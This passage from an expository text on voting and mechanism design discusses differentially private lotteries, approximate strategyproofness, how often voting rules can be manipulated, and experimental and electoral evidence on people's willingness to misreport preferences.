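This also limits how much a participant can gain by lying. Let U be her expected utility if she is honest. A misreport multiplies each option's probability by at most e^η, and her utilities are never negative, so her expected utility from lying is at most e^η · U. Since U is at most 1, she gains at most e^η − 1.

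Suppose 1,000 people vote on three options, which get 500, 400 and 400 approvals. At η = 0.1, the weights are e²⁵, e²⁰ and e²⁰, and the first option wins with probability 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁵), or about 0.987. Nobody can gain more than e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, by misreporting.

With 10,000 voters and the same shares, the leader is 1,000 approvals ahead instead of 100. The organiser can then reduce η to 0.01, which lowers the limit on anyone's gain to about 0.01, and the leader still wins with probability 0.987. A more careful calculation gives a tighter limit of about η/4, which is 0.025 for the smaller group and 0.0025 for the larger one.

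This tolerance can raise welfare in large groups. Suppose each of the ten people who shared a second choice is replaced by a camp of 1,000, and everyone approves their camp's favourite and the shared compromise. The compromise gets 10,000 approvals and each favourite gets 1,000. At η = 0.01, the exponential mechanism is practically certain to choose the compromise, which gives a welfare of 0.9, while random dictatorship still gives 0.1. With only ten voters and the same η, the mechanism would do little better than picking an option uniformly at random.

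Participants can also report utilities between 0 and 1, and the organiser can use the total for each option as its score. One report still changes each score by at most 1, so the limit on gains is the same. An option whose total is g below the best has a probability of at most e^(−ηg/2). With ten options and η = 0.01, the chance that the winner's total is more than 1,400 below the best is under 1%. Among 100,000 participants, a shortfall of 1,400 is 0.014 per participant. With 1,000 options, the corresponding shortfall is only about 2,300, so a long list of options reduces welfare much less here than under strict strategyproofness.

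Birrell and Pass also built an exponential version of their lottery, which uses each option's distance from winning instead of approvals. The table compares it with the linear version for three options and ε = 0.005, when both rivals are equally far from winning.

| Ballots that must change for a rival to win | Chance of a wrong winner, linear | Chance of a wrong winner, exponential |
|---|---|---|
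| 500 | 61% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.4% |

The exponential version is better in fairly close contests, but it never rules out an upset completely.

### Careless ballots

If a participant gains almost nothing by lying, she also loses almost nothing by filling in her ballot at random. In the vote with 10,000 people, she loses at most 0.01 by voting carelessly. If learning about the options takes more effort than avoiding that loss is worth to her, she has no selfish reason to do it, and the rule may combine honest but uninformed reports. Ordinary elections have the same problem because one vote rarely decides them, but under a rule designed to limit each person's influence, the problem is always present.

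Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz answered this objection by combining two rules. Their mechanism usually applies a differentially private rule, but with a small probability it applies one that leads to worse decisions and penalises every lie. The expected penalty can outweigh the small gain from lying under the first rule, which makes honesty strictly better than lying.

Occasionally choosing at random works well against misreporting if the mechanism can treat people individually. Suppose a city chooses sites for two clinics based on the addresses that residents report. Occasionally, it picks the sites at random and requires each resident to use the clinic nearer to her reported address. A false address may then send her to the wrong clinic. As the city grows, the possible gain from lying shrinks, but this risk doesn't.

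A public vote gives everyone the same outcome, so the penalty has to come from something like drawing one ballot and following it. With 10,000 voters, a liar's ballot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, so her expected penalty is at most 0.0001, too small to cancel a gain of 0.0025. No other penalty could solve the problem completely, because if honesty were always best, the hybrid would be strategyproof and all the welfare limits on strategyproof lotteries would apply to it. The penalty gives voters a reason to prefer an honest ballot to a random one, but that reason is weak in a large vote.

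### Close contests and coalitions

Close contests remain noisy. If the approvals among 1,000 voters are 500, 490 and 400, the exponential mechanism with η = 0.1 picks the leader only 62% of the time. Picking the runner-up loses little by the mechanism's own score, since it has only 10 fewer approvals, but the loss matters more to people who think the option with the most approvals has a right to win.

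Some of this noise is unavoidable. Switching one vote from c to b can change the plurality winner from a to b. That switch can raise the combined chance of b and c by at most ε in an ε-strategyproof lottery, so the lottery can't pick the plurality winner with probability above (1 + ε)/2 both before and after it, which is 52.5% at ε = 0.05. Birrell and Pass proved more generally that if a lottery with ε = 0.05 picks the same winner as a deterministic rule on three options at least 70% of the time at every profile, that rule is a dictatorship.

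Participants who lie together can gain more than one who lies alone. If t people change their ballots, the exponential mechanism's probabilities can grow by a factor of up to e^(tη), so each person's gain is at most e^(tη) − 1. At η = 0.01, this bound is 0.105 for ten people and 1.7 for a hundred, but the second figure is uninformative because no gain can exceed 1. Even under the more careful calculation, each of the hundred could gain up to 0.24.

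Birrell and Pass limit the total gain of a coalition instead of each member's gain. Each of t members can benefit from all t false ballots, so the total can grow with t². To keep it below ε, they make the lottery's weights fall about t² times more slowly. With three options and ε = 0.001, protecting against coalitions of ten means the chosen option can be up to 1.2 million ballots from winning. For coalitions of a hundred, that distance rises to 120 million ballots, more than the whole electorate in their example. If the limit of ε applied to each member's gain instead, the weights would need to fall only t times more slowly, and the distance for coalitions of a hundred would be 1.2 million ballots.

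These limits protect against a few friends who coordinate, but not against a party or union that can tell thousands of members how to vote. (Gains can also add up when the same people vote repeatedly.)

### What participants know about each other

In a large group, a participant usually has only a rough idea of how others will vote. An organiser who is willing to rely on this uncertainty can use ordinary rules without a lottery.

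Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, uses a measure similar to manipulability, called *susceptibility*. For large votes, he assumes that a participant knows the probability of each possible ballot and expects the others' ballots to be independent draws with those probabilities. Susceptibility is the most she can gain by misreporting, across all possible values of those probabilities.

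Under plurality with three options, the worst case is a participant whose favourite has no other support while everyone else is equally likely to vote for either of the other two. Switching to her second choice helps only if those two options tie or nearly tie. With N other voters, the chance of this is about √(2/(πN)), which is 0.025 for 1,000 voters, 0.008 for 10,000 and 0.0008 for a million. Plurality's susceptibility therefore shrinks as the group grows, but it remains manipulable however large the group is.

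The Borda count does worse. Suppose everyone else ranks a and b in the top two places, half in each order, and Cleo prefers a. If she ranks b last instead of second, b gets fewer points, so her lie can change the result in a wider range of close contests. The table assumes 1,000 other voters and uses formulas for large groups that Carroll (2013) proved in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*.

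| Number of options | Susceptibility of plurality | Susceptibility of Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.025 | at least 0.025 |
| 5 | at most 0.040 | at least 0.050 |
| 10 | at most 0.056 | at least 0.101 |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. With five or more options, it has the same lower bound as Borda. Carroll found that several rules that earlier researchers considered resistant to manipulation are more susceptible than plurality. Researchers commonly compare rules by counting the profiles at which someone can manipulate them, but a rule can do well on that count and still offer large gains to someone with certain beliefs.

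Lubin and Parkes's comparison with the cost of lying also applies to susceptibility. Carroll showed that if lying costs less than a rule's susceptibility, and the organiser knows nothing else about how people will behave, she can't rule out false reports that lead to the worst possible outcome.

The economists Azevedo and Budish use similar beliefs but consider only what happens as the group grows. A rule is *strategyproof in the large* if, for any probabilities that give every possible report some chance, the gain from lying approaches zero as the group grows. Plurality and Borda meet this standard because one ballot becomes less likely to matter in a larger group. The standard is harder to meet when each participant gets her own outcome. In an auction where winners pay what they bid, someone who values an item at $100 and expects $61 to be enough can save $39 by bidding $61, however many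 bidders there are. If all winners pay the same market price, her bid hardly affects what she pays in a large auction. Strategyproofness in the large can therefore identify badly designed auctions, but it gives little guidance on which voting rule to choose or how large a group must be.

The old impossibility returns if the gain from misreporting must be exactly zero. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2014) cites a theorem by McLennan about voters who see the other ballots as independent draws from the same distribution. If there are at least three options and honesty is optimal whatever that distribution is, an efficient rule that treats voters alike must be random dictatorship. Leung and colleagues showed that if the rule may be slightly inefficient, it must still be close to random dictatorship.

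They avoid the problem by assuming that people think in round numbers. A participant with *coarse beliefs* might expect 40% or 41% of voters to favour an option, but never 40.37%. She therefore expects any two options to be either equally popular or clearly different in popularity.

One of their rules, *repeated plurality elimination*, uses this gap. If an option leads every other by more than a certain margin, it wins. Otherwise, the rule eliminates every option that trails the leader by more than the margin and recounts the ballots with only the remaining options. If it can't eliminate any more, it picks the winner by plurality. The margin is a little larger than the random variation in vote totals, which is roughly the square root of the number of voters.

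For example, suppose there are a million voters and beliefs are rounded to whole percentages. Two options that a voter considers equally popular will usually finish within a few thousand votes of each other, while options she considers unequal should finish about 10,000 or more apart. A margin of 5,000 votes separates these cases almost perfectly, so she sees practically no chance of affecting which options survive. If she supports an outsider, she has no need to abandon it, because her ballot will count for her preferred finalist once the outsider is eliminated.

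A voter's expected gain from lying then shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. If utilities are also coarse, the gain is small enough that a penalty like the one in Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's hybrid can remove it. The final rule is exactly strategyproof for these beliefs once the group is large enough, and has only a tiny chance of choosing an inefficient outcome. But ranking an option higher can sometimes make it lose, as under instant-runoff voting.

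Leung and colleagues' assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a participant may also be unsure which coarse belief is correct. But it excludes detailed knowledge of individual ballots. If a small committee votes after a long discussion, or an organiser publishes a running count, participants may know enough to gain by misreporting in ways these results do not cover.

### Making a lottery acceptable

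An organiser who doesn't want to rely on what voters don't know still has to persuade them to accept a random draw. One way is to use chance only in contests where it is hard to avoid. In the vote with 5,000, 4,000 and 4,000 approvals, the exponential mechanism with η = 0.01 picks the wrong option about once in 75 draws. Raising η, the limit on gains, to 0.025 reduces this to about once in 100,000. With the same limit, Birrell and Pass's linear lottery, applied to the approval count, always picks the leader in this vote.

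Voters also need to be able to check the draw. The organiser can publish the counts and the formula, and divide 100,000 numbered tickets accordingly. In the example with η = 0.01, the leader gets 98,670 tickets and each of the others gets 665. Anyone can check that division. (Publishing exact counts gives up the privacy guarantee but doesn't change the limit on gains, as long as participants care only about who wins.)

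The winning number must come from a source that nobody can predict or control, such as dice thrown in public. Alternatively, each rival camp can submit a sealed number, and the organiser adds them up and keeps the last five digits of the total. The result is random as long as at least one camp picks its number at random and keeps it secret. Like the coin toss in a hybrid, the draw must take place after voting closes. Before the draw, the organiser should also rule out a second one, because otherwise the losers will ask for it.

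The objection that a lottery leaves too much to chance remains unanswered. Many places settle exact ties by lot, but people who accept that may still object when an option with 500 approvals loses to one with 490. Birrell and Pass's comparison with miscounted votes is only partly apt, because a recount can correct a mistake, whereas a lottery overrides the count by design. The objection is strongest in close contests, where a lottery also does most to discourage lying.

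If voters won't accept that, plurality without a lottery may be the better choice for a large group. With 10,000 voters and three options, a voter whose beliefs fit Carroll's model can expect to gain at most about 0.008 by lying. But that figure depends on what voters know, and someone who learns from a leaked count that two options are tied could gain as much as 1/2.

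## Testing a rule for profitable lies

Manipulability depends on the worst profile, which may never occur. An organiser who knows roughly what her group wants can also estimate how often a lie would benefit the liar, by how much, and how it would affect everyone else.

### How rare profitable lies can be

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes only that a profitable lie exists at some profile. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan showed that if a rule for choosing among three options is deterministic, treats all options alike and is not close to a dictatorship, such profiles cannot be so rare that nobody ever meets one.

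Suppose every participant's ranking is random, and the rule's outcome differs from that of each possible dictatorship on at least a share s of profiles. If one participant is picked at random and her ranking is replaced with another random one, the change is a profitable lie with probability at least C·s²/n, where n is the number of participants and C is a fixed constant.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to m ≥ 4 options. They proved that somebody can gain by lying in at least a share

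s² / (10,000 · n³ · m³⁰)

of all profiles. Their proof treats profiles as points and links two points if they differ in one person's ranking. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner. Many links cross the border between the regions where a and b win, and many cross the border between those of c and d. The proof draws a path from each a–b crossing to each c–d crossing. Somewhere on the path, at least three different winners lie within a few changed rankings of each other, and the original theorem then guarantees a profitable lie nearby. Only a limited number of paths can lead to the same lie, so there must be many lies.

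Even the version of the theorem that Isaksson and colleagues give as stronger for few options guarantees only one manipulable profile in 19 billion with ten participants, four options and s = 1/2. Familiar rules are manipulable far more often. The theorem matters because the bound shrinks only as a power of n and m, so a rule whose profitable lies become exponentially rare as the group grows must be getting closer to a dictatorship. Even under plurality, profitable lies become rarer as the group grows, because near ties are less common in larger groups.

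### Whether difficulty protects a rule

If profitable lies can't be made rare enough, they might still be hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began studying this possibility in 1989. Researchers have since proved that, for several rules, it is *NP-hard* to work out whether a lie can get a given option elected, so probably no method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows.

But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a participant may face an easier one. Isaksson and colleagues prove that if rankings are random, randomly reordering four neighbouring options on a random participant's ballot benefits that participant with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in n and m. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". The guaranteed probability is again too small to show that profitable lies are easy to find in practice, so that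 evidence has to come from experiments.

Five options can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a computer can try them all. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) did this for one voter in each of 600 elections with five voters and three to five options. They built these elections to test language models as voters, but have so far published only baselines for comparison. In the 300 elections where the voter could gain by lying, a random ballot succeeded 22% of the time, ranging from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting. But random ballots often backfire, and on average they improved the winner by only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best lie.

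Simple lies usually work for groups too. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) tested a strategy in which everyone who prefers a given challenger to the honest winner ranks that challenger first and the honest winner last. Under eight voting rules, this worked in 94% to 97% of the elections that any group could manipulate. It worked less often under instant-runoff voting and two-round runoffs, perhaps because the other lies that succeed there require some voters to support a weak candidate whom their real favourite can beat in the last round.

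### Which figures to report

How vulnerable a rule appears to profitable lies depends on the measure used. In one example, three participants choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. All rankings are equally likely, and each participant values her favourite at 1, her last choice at 0 and her second choice at a random number in between. A participant can gain by lying only if truthful votes would produce a three-way tie, which happens in 2/9 of profiles, and she values her second choice above 1/2.

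| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gain at any profile | 0.333 |
| Average gain available to one participant | 0.019 |
| Share of profiles in which somebody can gain | 19% |
| Average welfare when a participant who could gain stays honest | 0.53 |
| Average welfare when she lies | 0.67 |

The largest gain matters most when participants can recognise the worst profile, as in a committee whose members know each other's views. The average gain is more useful when people must decide whether to study the other votes before they know whether a lie will help. The share of profiles in which somebody could gain measures how often the organiser has reason to doubt the reports, but it counts small and large gains equally. Under the Nash product rule, for example, somebody could gain in nearly every simulated profile, but usually not much. The welfare figures show whether a lie harms the group. Here,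 lying helps the group on average because it replaces a three-way draw with an option that the liar also likes fairly well.

These figures assume that the liar knows how the others will vote. If Cleo knows only that each option is equally likely to be another person's favourite, voting for her second choice helps her in a three-way tie but loses her a certain win when one of the others shares her favourite. On average, she loses at least as much as she gains. An organiser should therefore report the gains for several levels of information about the other votes.

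### Fifty-four rules compared

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 rules in simulated three-candidate elections. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a German opinion survey in which people rate politicians. They used 610 surveys, typically with about 1,000 respondents each, and treated the ratings as utilities. The respondents had no obvious reason to give false ratings. Every set of three politicians in a survey made one election, which produced 126,637 elections in total. The other sources were an American survey and four mathematical models.

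For each election and rule, the researchers checked whether honest ballots elect the candidate with the highest total utility. They also checked whether the voters who prefer another candidate to the winner under honest ballots could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else voted honestly. The table gives results for the German data. *Condorcet–Hare* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting. *Range voting* elects the candidate with the highest total score from voters. *Maximin*, which the researchers call minimax, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad.

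| Rule | Elections that no group can manipulate | Elections in which honest ballots elect the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 100% | 52% |
| Condorcet–Hare | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Instant-runoff | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Maximin | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Black's rule | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Veto | 55.1% | 87.7% |
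| Range voting | 18.1% | 100% |

By these measures, allowing a little manipulability improves efficiency a lot, but allowing more adds very little. Moving from random dictatorship to Condorcet–Hare raises the share of best candidates by 43 percentage points and makes only 2% of elections manipulable. Moving from Condorcet–Hare to approval voting adds 0.2 points and makes another 26% manipulable. Plurality is worse than Condorcet–Hare on both measures.

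Range voting gets a perfect score by design, because its honest ballots are the same utilities that define the best candidate. The organiser can't count on those honest ballots, since some group could change the winner in 82% of the elections. Green-Armytage and colleagues did not measure welfare after manipulation.

They also proved that adding a Condorcet check can't make most rules easier for groups to manipulate. The proof covers any rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can elect whomever it likes. Suppose honest voting elects *a* under such a rule and no group can gain by changing its votes. Then no majority prefers another candidate *b* to *a*, because that majority could elect *b*. No other candidate can therefore be a Condorcet winner, so *a* still wins with the check added. Voters who prefer *b* to *a* already rank *b* higher, so they can't make *b* beat *a* head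 to head, and they can't elect *b* through the original rule either.

The results were similar for four of the six sources, all except a model that places everyone on a single line and one in which all rankings are equally likely. With equally likely rankings and 99 voters, groups could manipulate many rules in almost every election, because the candidates finish nearly level and even a modest group can change the winner. Under the same model, a lone voter can change the result less often as the electorate grows. Real elections are seldom so close, so a test that uses only equally likely rankings will exaggerate how often groups can manipulate them.

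### Manipulators that have to learn

A group that could change the result may not know enough to do so. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically, to measure how much information a lie requires. The networks came in 26 sizes, and each acted as one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options, under eight voting rules.

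Each network received its voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about honest preferences, such as the number of first choices for each option, the winner of each head-to-head vote, or only the overall winner. It then chose one of the possible rankings (720 with six options). The researchers scaled each voter's utilities from 0 to 1 and compared the network's average gain over thousands of new elections with that of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always finds the best lie. A network's average gain could be negative, because a lie based on partial information may backfire.

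Borda was highly manipulable even when the networks were given only the winner of each head-to-head vote. Giving them the margins of those votes helped substantially only against Borda and Black's rule. First-choice counts helped against plurality, but with six options they were almost useless against the other rules.

An ideal manipulator could gain more under instant-runoff voting than under some other rules, but the networks captured only a small part of that gain. Networks that knew only who would win under honest voting still achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal gain. Under maximin, the same information produced almost no gain or a loss. Maximin and Split Cycle, a newer rule that disregards the weakest defeats when majority preferences form a cycle, were the most resistant overall. When voters and options were points in a plane, even the best networks could not learn to profit from misreporting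 under either rule.

In two of the three preference models, the networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores. Manipulating this rule is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but that hardness gives little protection with six options or fewer.

These results seem to favour maximin, whereas Green-Armytage and colleagues' results favour instant-runoff voting and Condorcet–Hare, but the two studies measure different threats. Maximin is attractive for a small committee in which one member might lie using partial information. If large groups can coordinate their ballots, instant-runoff voting and Condorcet–Hare look safer. Neither study shows what happens to welfare when everyone votes strategically. Holliday and colleagues also leave open whether other kinds of network would find lies that theirs missed.

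### Estimating the gain from a sample

Averages from simulations are only estimates, and an organiser may want a limit on the gain from lying that holds with known confidence. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) shows how to compute one from sampled preferences. The limit applies to the most a participant can expect to gain if she knows her own preferences and how likely the others' preferences are, but not their actual reports. It doesn't apply to worst-case manipulability, because the worst case may occur at a profile that isn't in the sample.

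The method draws N samples of the other participants' preferences. For each true preference and each possible lie, it averages the gain from lying over all N samples, then takes the largest of these averages. The lie must stay the same across the samples because the liar can't see which one is real. Choosing the best lie separately for each sample would measure the gain of someone who knows every report.

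The true gain may be higher than the estimate, so Balcan and colleagues add a margin of

2√[(2d/N) · ln(eN/d)] + 2√[ln(2n/α)/(2N)].

α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures the complexity of the functions that give a participant's utility. With d = 10, five participants, 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.28. Utilities run from −1 to 1, so the margin equals 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

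A simpler calculation gives a smaller margin for rules that use rankings of a few options. As in the linear programme, it is enough to check how much each lie raises the chance of getting one of the liar's top r options. With three options there are six true rankings, five lies for each and two values of r, which makes 60 averages to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, none of the true averages exceeds its sampled value by more than √[2 ln(60/0.05)/N], with 95% confidence, where N is the number of samples. For 10,000 samples, this margin is 0.038 with three options and 0.053 with five. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The calculation assumes that the rule treats participants alike and that their preferences come from the same distribution.

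Both calculations also assume that a participant can infer nothing about others' preferences from her own. This is false if people in the same neighbourhood want similar things. Balcan and colleagues have a version that allows correlated preferences, but it also averages over the liar's own preferences, so it could miss a large incentive to lie that only a few people have.

When reports can be any number, a computer can't try every lie, and a coarse search may miss the best one. Suppose a bidder values an item at 1 in an auction where the winner pays her bid, and the highest rival bid always lies between 0.775 and 0.85. Bidding just above 0.85 gains her almost 0.15, but a search that tries only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 finds no gain. Balcan and colleagues proved that a fine enough grid works if the points where the outcome jumps are sufficiently spread out. They applied this to auctions,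 but voting outcomes have similar jumps when ballots ask for exact scores.

### A test protocol

An organiser can combine these methods into a test of any rule she is considering:

1. Collect preferences, including how strongly people feel, in a survey that doesn't affect the decision. Old ballots are a poor substitute, because some of them may already be lies. Then draw many random groups of the right size from the respondents.
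2. Apply the rule to each group exactly as it will work in practice, including how it breaks ties. If turnout is uncertain, test both odd and even numbers of voters. Holliday and colleagues found that one rule, Stable Voting, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number allows head-to-head ties.
3. Find each participant's best lie if she knows every ballot. With up to five or six options, the computer can try all rankings.
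4. Repeat the search for someone who has seen only a poll, and for someone who knows only how common each ranking is. To do this, sort the sampled profiles by what she would see, and choose the one ballot that does best on average within each set. Measure its gain on new profiles, since a lie that fits one sample well may have done so by luck.
5. Test groups by letting everyone who prefers a given challenger rank it first and the honest winner last.
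6. Recompute welfare from the true preferences, first with one liar and then with everyone who could gain lying at once.

The results can differ greatly depending on whether one participant lies or several do. In the three-way tie under plurality, for example, a participant may gain by voting for her second choice if the other two stay honest. If all three lie and their second choices differ, the vote is tied again and nobody gains.

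In a large group, random profiles may include too few close contests to test the rule properly. The organiser can add more close contests, much as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues filled half their benchmark with manipulable elections. She should leave these added profiles out of her estimate of how often lies are profitable, because they would inflate it.

If there are too many possible reports to try, the organiser can train a network to search for profitable lies. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* describes one way to do this, in which a network adjusts each voter's report to raise that voter's utility while the rule stays fixed. The organiser can run the rule to confirm that any lie the network finds is profitable. If the network finds none, profitable lies may still exist.

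The organiser should publish these limits along with the results. Even if an exhaustive search of 10,000 random profiles finds no profitable lie, as many as 3 in 10,000 profiles could contain one, at 95% confidence. The results also hold only if preferences stay roughly as they were in the survey. If a new option splits the group into nearly equal camps, close contests will become more common, and the organiser will have to collect new preferences and repeat the test.

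## What misreporting costs people and how often they do it

The case for tolerating a small ε assumes that lying itself lowers a participant's utility, apart from its effect on the outcome. If every lie lowers it by at least ε, honesty is optimal for her under an ε-strategyproof rule, whatever the others report.

The scale matters because ε is a share of what each person has at stake, while the burden of lying is time, money or discomfort. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a lie takes an hour, which Ana and Ben each value at $20. If Ana's best option is worth $100 more to her than her worst, she can gain at most $5 by lying, so she stays honest. If Ben's best option is worth $10,000 more to him than his worst, he can gain up to $500, and losing an hour won't deter him. As a share of what each has at stake, the hour is worth 0.2 to Ana and 0.002 to Ben.

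### Information, effort and dislike of lying

Participants may have to find out what the others will report, work out a profitable lie, and overcome a dislike of lying.

Finding out how others will vote takes a lot of effort in a large anonymous group and almost none in a committee that has just discussed the options. A participant makes this effort before she knows whether a lie would help, so she should compare it with the average gain from lying. In the three-person plurality vote from the previous section, the largest gain was 0.333 but the average was only 0.019. She would therefore not investigate if the effort reduced her utility by 0.02. But if she learns the other votes from a leak or a published poll, she no longer needs to investigate and may be able to gain the full 0.333 by lying.

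Working out a lie is easy when there are few options, and one person can do it for many. A party that tells 10,000 supporters how to vote spreads the effort so thinly that it hardly costs each of them anything. (People who vote together repeatedly can also spread it over many decisions.)

The remaining deterrent is a participant's own dislike of lying, which nobody else can take on for her. If information and instructions are free, that dislike alone must be worth at least ε to keep her honest.

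### A slight preference for honesty

Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen study what an organiser can achieve if people prefer honesty only slightly. They call a participant *partially honest* if she tells the truth whenever lying would not get her a better outcome. They assume that participants know each other's preferences and the organiser does not. With at least three participants, one of them partially honest, the organiser can achieve almost any goal in equilibrium. The main condition is that the goal permits any option that all participants but one rank first.

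In a mechanism of this kind, each participant reports everyone's preferences (the profile) and a number. If all participants, or all but one, report the same profile, the organiser picks the right option for that profile. Otherwise, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome. If nobody cared about honesty, everyone might report the same false profile, since no single dissenter could change the result. A partially honest participant would report the true profile instead, because she prefers to tell the truth when doing so doesn't affect the outcome.

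Navin Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Richard Holden looked for simpler mechanisms that work when the organiser can punish one participant without affecting another. Suppose Ana and Ben both know the truth, and the organiser uses Ana's report only to check Ben's, fining him if the two differ. Ana gains nothing by lying, so even a slight preference for honesty is enough to make her tell the truth. Ben expects this and tells the truth to avoid the fine.

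These results don't justify a positive ε, because a partially honest participant still lies whenever she can gain from it. Voters also rarely know each other's full preferences, and an organiser usually can't fine them. To defend a tolerance of 0.05, the organiser needs evidence that people would give up gains of up to 0.05 to avoid lying.

### Rules that work only when people lie

Designers usually consider only rules under which people report honestly. They rely on the *revelation principle*, which holds that if a rule achieves some result when people lie, another rule can achieve it when they are honest. For example, if Cleo prefers c but would vote for b under the first rule, the second rule can count her honest report of c as a vote for b.

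When lying is costly, this replacement also removes the cost, which may have been the only thing stopping other people from telling the same lie. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example with a seller, Pam, and a buyer, Beth. Pam has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and she can disguise it with dyes and scents. The table shows what each disguise costs her.

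| Actual condition | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Selling a crate is worth 20 to Pam. Beth wants to buy fresh and decent crates but not rotten ones. If she accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and still gain 10. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam will spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but she won't spend the 30 needed to do the same for a rotten one. Beth then buys exactly the crates she wants, even though Pam misrepresents every decent one. No truthful rule can do this, because it would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam would then disguise rotten crates as decent.

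In the journal version, Kephart and Conitzer (2021) give conditions under which the revelation principle still holds. One is that all of a participant's false reports cost her the same amount. Under the old rule, she could get the outcome meant for someone else at no more than that cost. Under the new rule, she always bears the full cost, so lying is no more attractive than before. Beth's difficulty arises because some false reports cost more than others.

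*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) argues that Roger Myerson's more general 1982 version of the revelation principle still holds when misreporting is costly. Kephart describes a similar approach, in which participants first state their true type at no cost and the designer then asks each of them for a particular costly report. He objects that this doesn't help the designer with the sometimes hard problem of choosing which report to ask for. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the best rule is NP-hard when the standard principle fails, even with only two outcomes.

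The linear programme for small groups evaluates each rule as if every report were honest. If some lies cost more than others, a rule designed on the assumption that people will lie might do better than any rule the programme finds. But people would waste effort on lying under such a rule, as Pam wastes 10 on every decent crate, and it would penalise anyone who refused to lie.

### How much people dislike lying

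*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 experiments with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, each participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know what an honest group would report on average.

Abeler and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a maximum payment of $1, they took home about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for an honest group.

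Higher stakes hardly changed this. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the average by no more than 0.005 in either direction. Participants who reported repeatedly claimed somewhat less.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. When they raised the chance of drawing the better-paid result from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high claim looks less suspicious when high draws are common. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. Leading participants to expect more high claims from others had no clear effect. Only two of the explanations they considered fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

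The wish to look honest probably matters much less in a vote, because nobody can tell from a vote for b that the voter prefers c, whereas someone who claims to have rolled a six may arouse suspicion. Many people also don't think of a tactical vote as a lie. The experiments may therefore overstate how much participants in a group decision would give up to stay honest.

People also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Some lied only partly, reporting the second-highest result of a six-sided die more often than chance would produce it. But an average of 0.234 could also arise if 23% of people claimed the maximum and everyone else was honest, so an organiser can't conclude from it that a typical person will resist three-quarters of all temptations.

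However, *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that also covers other kinds of task, found that dishonesty varies with the size of the reward. A decision that affects someone's home or business involves far more than $50.

### Tactical votes in real elections

Elections provide evidence with higher stakes, but researchers see only the ballots, not voters' true preferences. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, got around this by using Germany's two-vote system. Each voter casts a list vote for a party, which largely determines the parties' shares of seats, and a candidate vote in the district's plurality contest. Voters have little reason to misreport on the list vote, but supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning do better to give their candidate vote to someone else.

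Spenkuch compared the two votes by precinct in 2005 and 2009. A hopeless candidate would gain one percentage point in a precinct for every extra point her party gained on the list vote if everyone voted sincerely, and nothing if everyone voted strategically. He estimated from the actual gain per point that about 35% of voters abandon their favourite candidate when she has no chance. They tended to switch to the candidate of a likely coalition partner, and voters were more likely to switch if they had an acceptable alternative. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner.

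Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, studied elections in Japan and estimated that 63% to 85% of voters are strategic, meaning that they consider which contests their votes could decide. But they estimated that only 1.4% to 4.2% vote for someone other than their favourite. A strategic voter whose favourite is a serious contender will usually still vote for that candidate.

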